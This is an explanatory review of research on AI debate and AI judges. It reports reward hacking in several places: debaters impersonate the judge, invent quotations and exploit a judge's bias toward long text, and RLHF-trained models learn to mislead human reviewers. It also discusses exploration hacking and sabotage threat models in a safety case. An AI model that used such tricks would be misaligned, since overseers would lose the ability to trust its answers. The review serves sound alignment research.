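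The kind of evidence people relied on may have mattered more. In a story about a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence, such as heel marks in a carpet, were right. Only 4 of the other 16 were right, and many of the 16 had focused on a colonel with large pockets. The pattern did not hold in a story about a missing quarterback, where people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

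Liu and colleagues also report that readers were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute this to speaking order. However, the honest side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the difference could equally well come from the stories.

### When a plausible explanation is enough

No such tricks were needed to mislead the AI judges tested by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. Each of 14 models looked at an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, and decided whether a given answer to a question about it was correct. There were 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The judges saw each answer alone and then with different explanations, all written by another model to support it. The average results were:

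| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary explanation made judges about 13 points less likely to reject wrong answers, the same effect as deliberate persuasion. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, and the techniques that other models rated as more rhetorical worked no better than the rest. Threats and dense information were at opposite ends of that scale but had almost the same effect.

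The judges became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, but on average they got no clearly better or worse at telling them apart. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would miss the change. Acceptance was weak evidence even without an explanation. By the earlier odds calculation, a user who starts at even odds should be about 57% confident in an answer that these judges accept without an explanation and about 55% confident in one they accept with a plain justification. In training, though, the judge would now approve a wrong answer 70% of the time instead of 58%, so a system would gain by adding an explanation whether or not its answer was right.

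Two controls suggest that the judges were responding to the content of the explanations. Empty filler made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. Plausible explanations also led judges to reverse confident verdicts. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted that answer 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation, but only 10% of the time with filler.

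Knowing the subject helped judges, but persuasive explanations still misled them. On a separate set of easy questions, the judges could answer 93% by themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 77% when they saw a persuasive one. Explanations had the largest effect on the open-source models, whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points in the main test. Two of the six commercial models rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, by 2 to 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 to 11 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. Telling a judge to be conservative raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by about 23 points for one model and lowered it by a point for another.

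Nobody argued the other side in this experiment, so it resembles consultancy more than debate. An opponent might have pointed to the part of the image that contradicted the answer. But judges still lean towards accepting answers when there is a critic. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, wrongly accepted answers made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models and procedures.

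### When a fact-check makes a judge less accurate

A judge who distrusts both sides might check a few of their statements and, if one side's hold up, give more credence to its claims that she can't check. Suppose a garage says that a car has done 90,000 miles and that its gearbox is about to fail. The owner sees 90,000 on the odometer and is more inclined to believe the garage about the gearbox. But the odometer would show the same figure if the gearbox were fine, so she has learned only that the garage tells the truth about something it knew she could check.

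A small experiment posted online in 2026 produced mistakes of this kind. Two copies of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, debated 106 questions about three fictional worlds, and only they could read the descriptions of those worlds. Before deciding, the judge could ask another copy, which did have the description, whether the text supported particular statements. The judge was either a further copy of the same model or a much smaller one. The dishonest debater won this often, over 318 debates for each entry:

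| Judge | No checks | Up to 1 check | Up to 2 checks | Up to 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

With one check, the larger judge chose the wrong side in 28 debates instead of 6. The increases for the smaller judge are less certain, and its rise from 18.6% to 21.4% could easily be due to chance.

The smaller judge mostly made the same mistake as the car owner. In about 80% of the debates that it got right without checks but wrong with them, it checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, was told that the statement was true, and wrongly credited that debater's whole case. The larger judge was more often misled by bad answers from the checker. For example, it asked whether the text said that somebody had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but said nothing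 about a dispute. The checker answered "no", which discredited an honest debater who was right about the payment.

The second problem is partly a fault of the set-up, since a better checker would have answered that the text did not address the point. The first is harder to remove. A check helps only if it would probably have given a different result had the debated answer been false, and the judge has to recognise which statements meet that condition. Interactive proofs avoid this difficulty because the protocol chooses the checks at random. In an ordinary debate, a dishonest debater can supply plenty of true statements for the judge to confirm. The larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates when it could make up to 20 checks, but a judge with a 1.9% error rate would also make none in that many debates almost half the time.

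### Persuasion by sheer quantity

AI systems can produce such statements faster than any person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems and the debaters each held typed conversations with members of the public about one of ten positions on British policy. The AI systems moved people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. The debaters then had about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the same AI, but were still 4.1 points behind. The gap closed only when the AI had to match the debaters' message length and writing speed.

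In another test, the AI had to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. It raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

The advantage seems to come from making more claims. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners also could barely tell which persuaders were unreliable. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

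These results show that people in such conversations do little to screen out false claims, but not that AI can make a false conclusion as convincing as a true one. Policy positions and decisions to donate can't be checked against a known correct answer, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask the AI to defend something known to be false. The link between inaccurate claims and persuasion is also only a correlation, because nobody replaced true claims with false ones to see whether listeners were persuaded as much.

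The listeners also heard only one side. In a debate, the opponent can write just as fast, and the rules can limit length. Carro and colleagues capped each turn at 100 words. A cap also leaves the honest side less room to explain a subtle error, which was the difficulty in the physics debates. The effects on people's attitudes faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but this doesn't help a judge who gives a verdict straight after the argument.

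*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested whether AI systems argue equally well for things they do not believe, using questions without an objective answer. Carro and colleagues first recorded which side each model favoured, then let it choose a side to defend before a judge described as having a conflicting outlook. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. They were more persuasive when defending their stated beliefs, but in direct comparisons their arguments against those beliefs were rated higher for quality.

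Sincere arguments were more persuasive, which gives some support to the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But this would help a judge only where the model's beliefs are true, because a model that sincerely holds a false belief would have the same advantage in defending it. The models' preference for the judge's side is also worrying, because a debater that tells judges what they already think gives them no reason to correct a mistake. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues measured how often an AI system can defeat the truth when it knows the truth and has a capable opponent.

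### Juries whose members share blind spots

Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, Voudouris and colleagues call exploiting such errors *judge hacking* and propose diverse juries to reduce the risk.

The ledger debate can show how few errors a dishonest debater needs. Suppose 1% of the payments are in a foreign currency, and the judge always misreads those. Alice puts her false $700 in one of them. Bob disputes the half that contains the error every time and leads the judge to the right entry. The judge looks it up, misreads it and says that it matches. Alice wins every debate, although the judge reads 99% of the entries correctly. If the judge had instead misread entries at random 1% of the time, Alice would have won only one debate in a hundred, and a second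 and third reading would have prevented most of those wins. Bob's perfect play doesn't protect the judge here, because his job ends when he has shown the judge the evidence.

A jury helps if its members have different blind spots. Suppose there are many kinds of entry and each juror always misreads 10% of those kinds. If the jurors' blind spots are independent, a majority of three misreads only 2.8% of the kinds, and a majority of nine misreads about 0.09%. Alice then has far fewer kinds to exploit, though she still wins whenever she finds one. If all nine jurors misread the same 10%, she can beat the jury as easily as she can beat a single juror.

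AI judges look much more like the second jury. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any text, with language models from three companies. The language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident mistakes, compared with the roughly 50% expected if errors were independent. Handing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model therefore improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with ideal settings. Some of these shared "errors" may only reflect a different rating convention, because the study measured errors against human ratings and most of the judges gave lower scores than the people did.

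*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well small language models could judge whether solutions were correct when given the reference answer. The five best were each right about 89% of the time. Three judges of that quality would reach nearly 97% by majority vote if their errors were independent, but the best of the ten possible three-model juries from these five beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

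One can put a number on the overlap. In a simple model, three judges who are each right 70% of the time give one shared verdict in a fraction ρ of cases and decide independently in the rest. Then

majority accuracy = 0.784 − 0.084ρ

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that, on one set of test questions, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.7, the three judges reach 72.5% accuracy. At 0.95 they reach 70.4%, and almost all of the benefit of voting is gone. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

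Adding judges can even reduce accuracy. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best judge was more accurate alone than the panel, because weaker judges who repeated one another's mistakes outvoted it. But the same paper cites 2024 work by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller, varied models beat a single large judge on six datasets. Rao and Callison-Burch, however, cite research on more than 350 models which found that larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) attributes the dependence between judges to shared training data, model families and later training. If so, using judges from several companies will not by itself make a panel diverse.

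Human juries may do better. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, voting helped people more than it helped AI judges. But people can also share errors. In one of Liu and colleagues' detective stories, about a missing briefcase, 29% of the readers who explained their verdict were right. A majority vote among three such readers would be right about 20% of the time.

Recruiting jurors with different backgrounds may not be enough to prevent this, because the same large number of claims may still persuade jurors who differ in age and politics. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their listeners into 49 overlapping subgroups by demographic, political and psychological traits. In 45 of them, the AI systems were significantly more persuasive than people.

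## Does training AI systems to convince a judge make them truthful?

A kind of error that every juror misses does little harm if an AI system makes it once in a thousand answers. But training makes highly rewarded answers more likely, so it can make such errors usual for the system.

Suppose a system gets 60% of its maths problems right. The judge approves 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so it approves 62% of ordinary answers overall. Once in a thousand answers, the system also claims that an examiner has already confirmed the result. The judge approves 95% of those answers, although only 10% of them are right. In a simple model of training where approval is the reward, each round multiplies the odds of using this trick by the ratio of the two approval rates, 0.95 ÷ 0.62, or about 1.53.

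| Rounds of training | Answers that use the trick | Average reward | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.62 | 60% |
| 10 | 7% | 0.64 | 57% |
| 15 | 38% | 0.74 | 41% |
| 20 | 84% | 0.90 | 18% |

An experiment on the untrained system would hardly have revealed the trick, and anyone who watched only the reward would think the system was improving.

### Two experiments from 2024

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in small language models that nobody had told to mislead. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Both received rewards that imitated human judgement. For example, the second model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of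 their own.

People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a passage and ten for a program. In all three set-ups they approved more answers after training, although the answers were hardly more often correct:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
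|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. But those programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers thought of. In one case the trained model's program got through review although it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed the reviewer's first test.

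A reward for passing two tests is a crude stand-in for human feedback, so the result for programs may partly reflect that choice of reward. Training with the general preference data, which is much closer to what developers used at the time, had the same effect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

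Those models had no opponent. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates against copies of itself about stories that the judge could not read. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training the same model as a lone consultant increased how often the judge sided with it from 36% to 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate.

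The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' skill also carried over to a second AI judge better than the consultants' did, which suggests that some of what the consultants had learned was specific to the first judge.

Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading speeches by two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. Since the debaters had evidence the judge couldn't see, the extra quotations probably explain much of the gain. Arnesen and colleagues also assigned the sides, so one debater always had to defend a wrong answer. Their result shows that training can make debaters more useful to a judge, but it can't show whether a system that picks its own answer will pick the true one more often.

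### A generator, a critic and a fixed judge

A team at Google DeepMind let the system choose. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to play two roles. As the generator, Alice, it solves a maths problem and gives a final answer. As the critic, Bob, it reads Alice's solution and writes a critique. A weaker model then judges whether Alice's final answer is right. (Kenton also led the 2024 experiments with untrained debaters.)

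The judge votes eight times on each debate. Alice's reward is r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If she gets six of the eight votes, she earns 0.75 and he earns 0.25. Both can reason privately before they write, and the judge reads only what they choose to show.

The debaters were a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems set aside for testing. This was slightly more than the debating model solved at first, but the debating model soon overtook it. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, and each had a known answer. In the debate runs, Kenton and colleagues used these answers only to track the training. They compared debate with training in which Alice faced the judge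 without a critic, and with training in which the known answers determined her reward.

They measured the judge's performance with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is 1 for a judge who is always right and about 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth:

MCC = (right accepted × wrong rejected − wrong accepted × right rejected) ÷ √(all accepted × all rejected × all right × all wrong)

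Suppose 70 of a system's 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts 63 of those and 6 of the wrong ones has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.69. If the system learns to persuade the judge, and the judge now accepts 68 right answers and 27 wrong ones, the judge's MCC drops to 0.15, even though 71% of the verdicts are still correct.

When Alice faced the judge alone, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC fell too. With Bob there, the MCC held steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The peaks on the test problems were 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it and 77.3% with rewards from the known answers. Debate therefore recovered a little under half of what Alice lost by having a fallible judge:

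share of the gap recovered = (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 45%

The 45% is a rough figure, based on four debate runs, three runs without a critic and one run with known answers. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the bottom of its estimated range, the share would be only 23%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

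The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer can't tell when accuracy peaks without known answers. Debate is meant for tasks that lack them, such as open-ended research, where the developer sees only that the reward keeps rising. Suppose accuracy peaks at 72.6% after 300 steps and then falls by one point every 50 steps. A developer who stops after 1,000 steps gets 58.6% accuracy. If accuracy instead levels off at 74.7%, stopping late makes little difference.

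Slower learning may explain some of this stability, since it would also delay a system in finding the judge's weaknesses. For the debates, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. But accuracy had levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and matches between earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob suggest neither improved much after that. Slower learning alone would not obviously produce a higher peak followed by a long plateau.

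### What Alice learned

Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments in her solutions as if she were the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of her answers by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

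Tricks like these may carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does, because they work on any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the Alice trained on known answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, while the ability to convince the judge carried over better. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool might therefore affect how a system answers many others.

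With Bob there, Alice no longer impersonated anyone, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally blamed the problem. Kenton and colleagues do not know exactly why a critic has this effect. Showing the judge two solutions to compare and making Alice write in short numbered steps were simpler remedies, but both made matters worse.

They also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and once wrote that she was supposed to. Later in training she ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak as before. They call this a relatively mild test and have not yet tried it on a model that learned to mislead through earlier training.

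### When the critic hacks the judge

These results depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, and Bob soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. If the judge sides with Bob whatever Alice writes, she gets almost no reward for either right or wrong answers, so training no longer steers her towards the right ones.

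Kenton and colleagues think that current models will probably hack the judge in debate training unless the rules restrain them. They limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a critique ran over the limit. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words the debater Bob used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debates.

The limit can let a false answer go unrefuted if Bob has too little room to explain a subtle error, as happened in the physics debates. Competition maths may be a favourable case, since Bob can often point to a single bad step.

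Bob's instructions made no lasting difference. One version told him to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But his reward was higher when Alice lost, and by the end he rarely conceded anything. Telling him to argue against Alice produced the same behaviour. He pointed out steps that she had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems.

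Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. After training, a developer would use only Alice's first answer, and they want that answer to withstand the strongest attack available. They concede that Bob's tricks do "not necessarily inspire confidence". The same model plays both roles, so it learns to bluff as Bob while learning to solve problems as Alice. Training made Alice's answers correct more often, which is a narrower result than making the model truthful. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect on deception to future work.

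They also found that it's hard to teach Bob to persuade the judge of the truth. In a separate experiment, they rewarded him using the known answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when his reward depended on his own verdict, but improved only slowly when it depended on getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. Bob could recognise many errors and had every incentive to report them honestly, so the difficulty was finding a message that the judge would act on. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy for him to learn from.

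### A weaker judge and another round

To test debate with a less capable judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Without Bob, Alice hacked this judge very quickly. Bob's critique slowed the decline in MCC, and a reply from Alice slowed it further. With both, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, adding the reply made no difference.

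The transcripts are less encouraging than the numbers. Bob routinely made up quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and he easily swayed the judge when she could not reply. In debates where she could reply, she used capital letters and made accusations of her own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer exchanges, so the extra round seems to have helped without making either side argue honestly.

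### How accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Another team posted a smaller training experiment online in 2026, with less reassuring results. It used the open model Qwen3-30B as proposer and critic on problems from an older maths collection, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, and debate did better than training without a critic, though not as well as training on known answers. But the judge became much worse. In the four-turn version, it rejected more and more correct solutions after the first 50 steps.

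The critic had learned to call every solution inadequate. It often agreed in its first turn that the solution looked correct, then called it wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

A proposer can improve even when a critic misleads the judge into rejecting most right solutions. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts only 16 of them, along with 1 of the 20 wrong ones. The judge's verdict is correct 35% of the time. But if each accepted solution earns a reward of 1, a right solution earns 0.20 on average and a wrong one 0.05, so training still favours right solutions. A critic that hacks the judge lowers the reward for all solutions, and the proposer can keep learning until right and wrong ones earn about the same. A proposer that hacks the judge does more direct damage, because it raises the reward for wrong solutions.

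Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a cheaper substitute for training called *best-of-n* selection, which leaves the model unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each of 28 questions, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The questions involved programming, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean. To imitate a proposer under pressure to win, Arcadia Alignment calculated what would happen if it drew n answers at random and kept the one that the judge rated highest. If the judge ranks N answers from worst (1) to best (N), the chance of keeping the one in place k is

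(k ÷ N)ⁿ − ((k − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

With ten draws from 50 answers, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of selection instead of 2%.

On the programming problems, selecting for the judge's approval alone made the proposer less accurate, but selection made it more accurate when the judge also read a critique. A rebuttal helped further on the programming problems and puzzles but did harm on the Lean proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no measurable difference compared with using ordinary ones. This broadly agrees with the untrained debates of Elasky and colleagues, where the critic's first message produced nearly all the benefit.

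In one example, a critique succeeded for a partly wrong reason. A program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point in a network. An ordinary critique tested the formula for a walker starting at a central point with two neighbours, and got 6 for both the formula and the true value. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A more damaging critique put the true value at 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true value is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the first neighbour and then four more on average to reach the other. The second critique was therefore right that the program failed on this input, but wrong about the true value. The judge had to answer in a single word and gave no sign of having checked that figure.

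The designs differ in several ways that could explain the results:

| | Kenton and colleagues | The smaller training experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to win | Full training | Training on a smaller scale | Selection among fixed samples |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B, one-word verdict |
| Length of a critique | At most 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, perhaps 500 words | One to three paragraphs |
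| Last to speak in the basic debate | Critic | Critic | Critic |
| Generator's accuracy | Rises, then holds | Rises | Usually rises |
| Effect of a stronger critic | Keeps the judge reliable if critiques are short | Judge rejects right answers | Too small to measure |

Speaking last gives the critic an advantage, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in the main DeepMind runs. The length limit is a more likely cause. The smaller experiment allowed critiques several times as long, and DeepMind's own runs went wrong without a limit. Kenton and colleagues instead emphasise the choice of problems, arguing that Qwen had nearly mastered the older collection before training, so the other team had to handicap it by restricting its reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic also finds few real errors on easy problems, so it gets more practice at inventing them. Nobody has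 varied these features one at a time, so the explanation remains a guess.

The disagreement about whether the critic needs training may depend on how strongly the proposer, Alice, is optimized to win. In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. Over a long training run, Alice can presumably learn what an unchanging critic misses, just as she learns what the judge misses. Best-of-n selection cannot show this, because it only chooses among answers the model already gives. It also treats each question separately, so it would miss a trick that Alice learns on one problem and uses on others.

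### What a developer would still have to show

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched one for a system trained by debate. The system would do AI research in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours at a time, then its developers would take out a written report and reset the data centre. The argument rests on four claims, and UK AISI does not think current techniques can support them strongly.

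The developer would have to show that training had come close to an equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing strategy. The matches between earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob are some evidence, since both had largely stopped improving. But training can stall at a mediocre strategy. A system might also avoid trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them, which UK AISI calls *exploration hacking* and regards as a major gap in the argument. One proposed test is to hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, Bob was probably not missing much. Bob improved slowly at persuading the judge of the truth, so there may be better critiques that training had not found. The sketch was also written with prover-estimator debate in mind, and when Guan and Hou tried to train that version, training ended in strategies that exploited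 the estimator.

A system at equilibrium must also seldom make errors. Debate made errors less common in the DeepMind experiment, but Alice was still wrong about a quarter of the time. Most of those errors probably reflect the difficulty of the problems, since she was wrong 23% of the time even when trained with rewards based on known answers. They still count as errors here because the sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers. To support the claim that errors are rare, UK AISI wants a proof that the debate reaches the same answer as a judge who could examine every argument and counterargument, along with evidence that the people whose judgements it relies on make few systematic errors. The experiment's debate, which had one critique of at most 150 words, has no such proof, and its judge had a known bias toward long text.

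The error rate must then stay low once the system is in use. UK AISI proposes to keep training the system on debates about its own answers and actions as it works. This would be dangerous if further training made accuracy collapse, so the long plateau in Alice's accuracy is encouraging. However, the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, and a research system would keep encountering new kinds of task.

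Finally, the remaining errors have to be tolerable. None of these experiments shows whether they are, because that depends on what the system can do and how many bad actions it would take to cause serious harm. Suppose the system takes 2,000 actions per run and could sabotage the research with ten bad ones. If it makes errors independently in 0.1% of its actions, it will make two on average, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 20,000. At an error rate of 1%, the average is 20 and the chance of ten or more is over 99%.

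If a system aimed to cause harm, its errors would not be independent. UK AISI therefore assumes that every error does as much damage as it could, and relies on the resets to stop the system from continuing a plan across runs. The sketch does not cover uses in which a single bad action could be catastrophic, because further training can correct the system only after it has acted.
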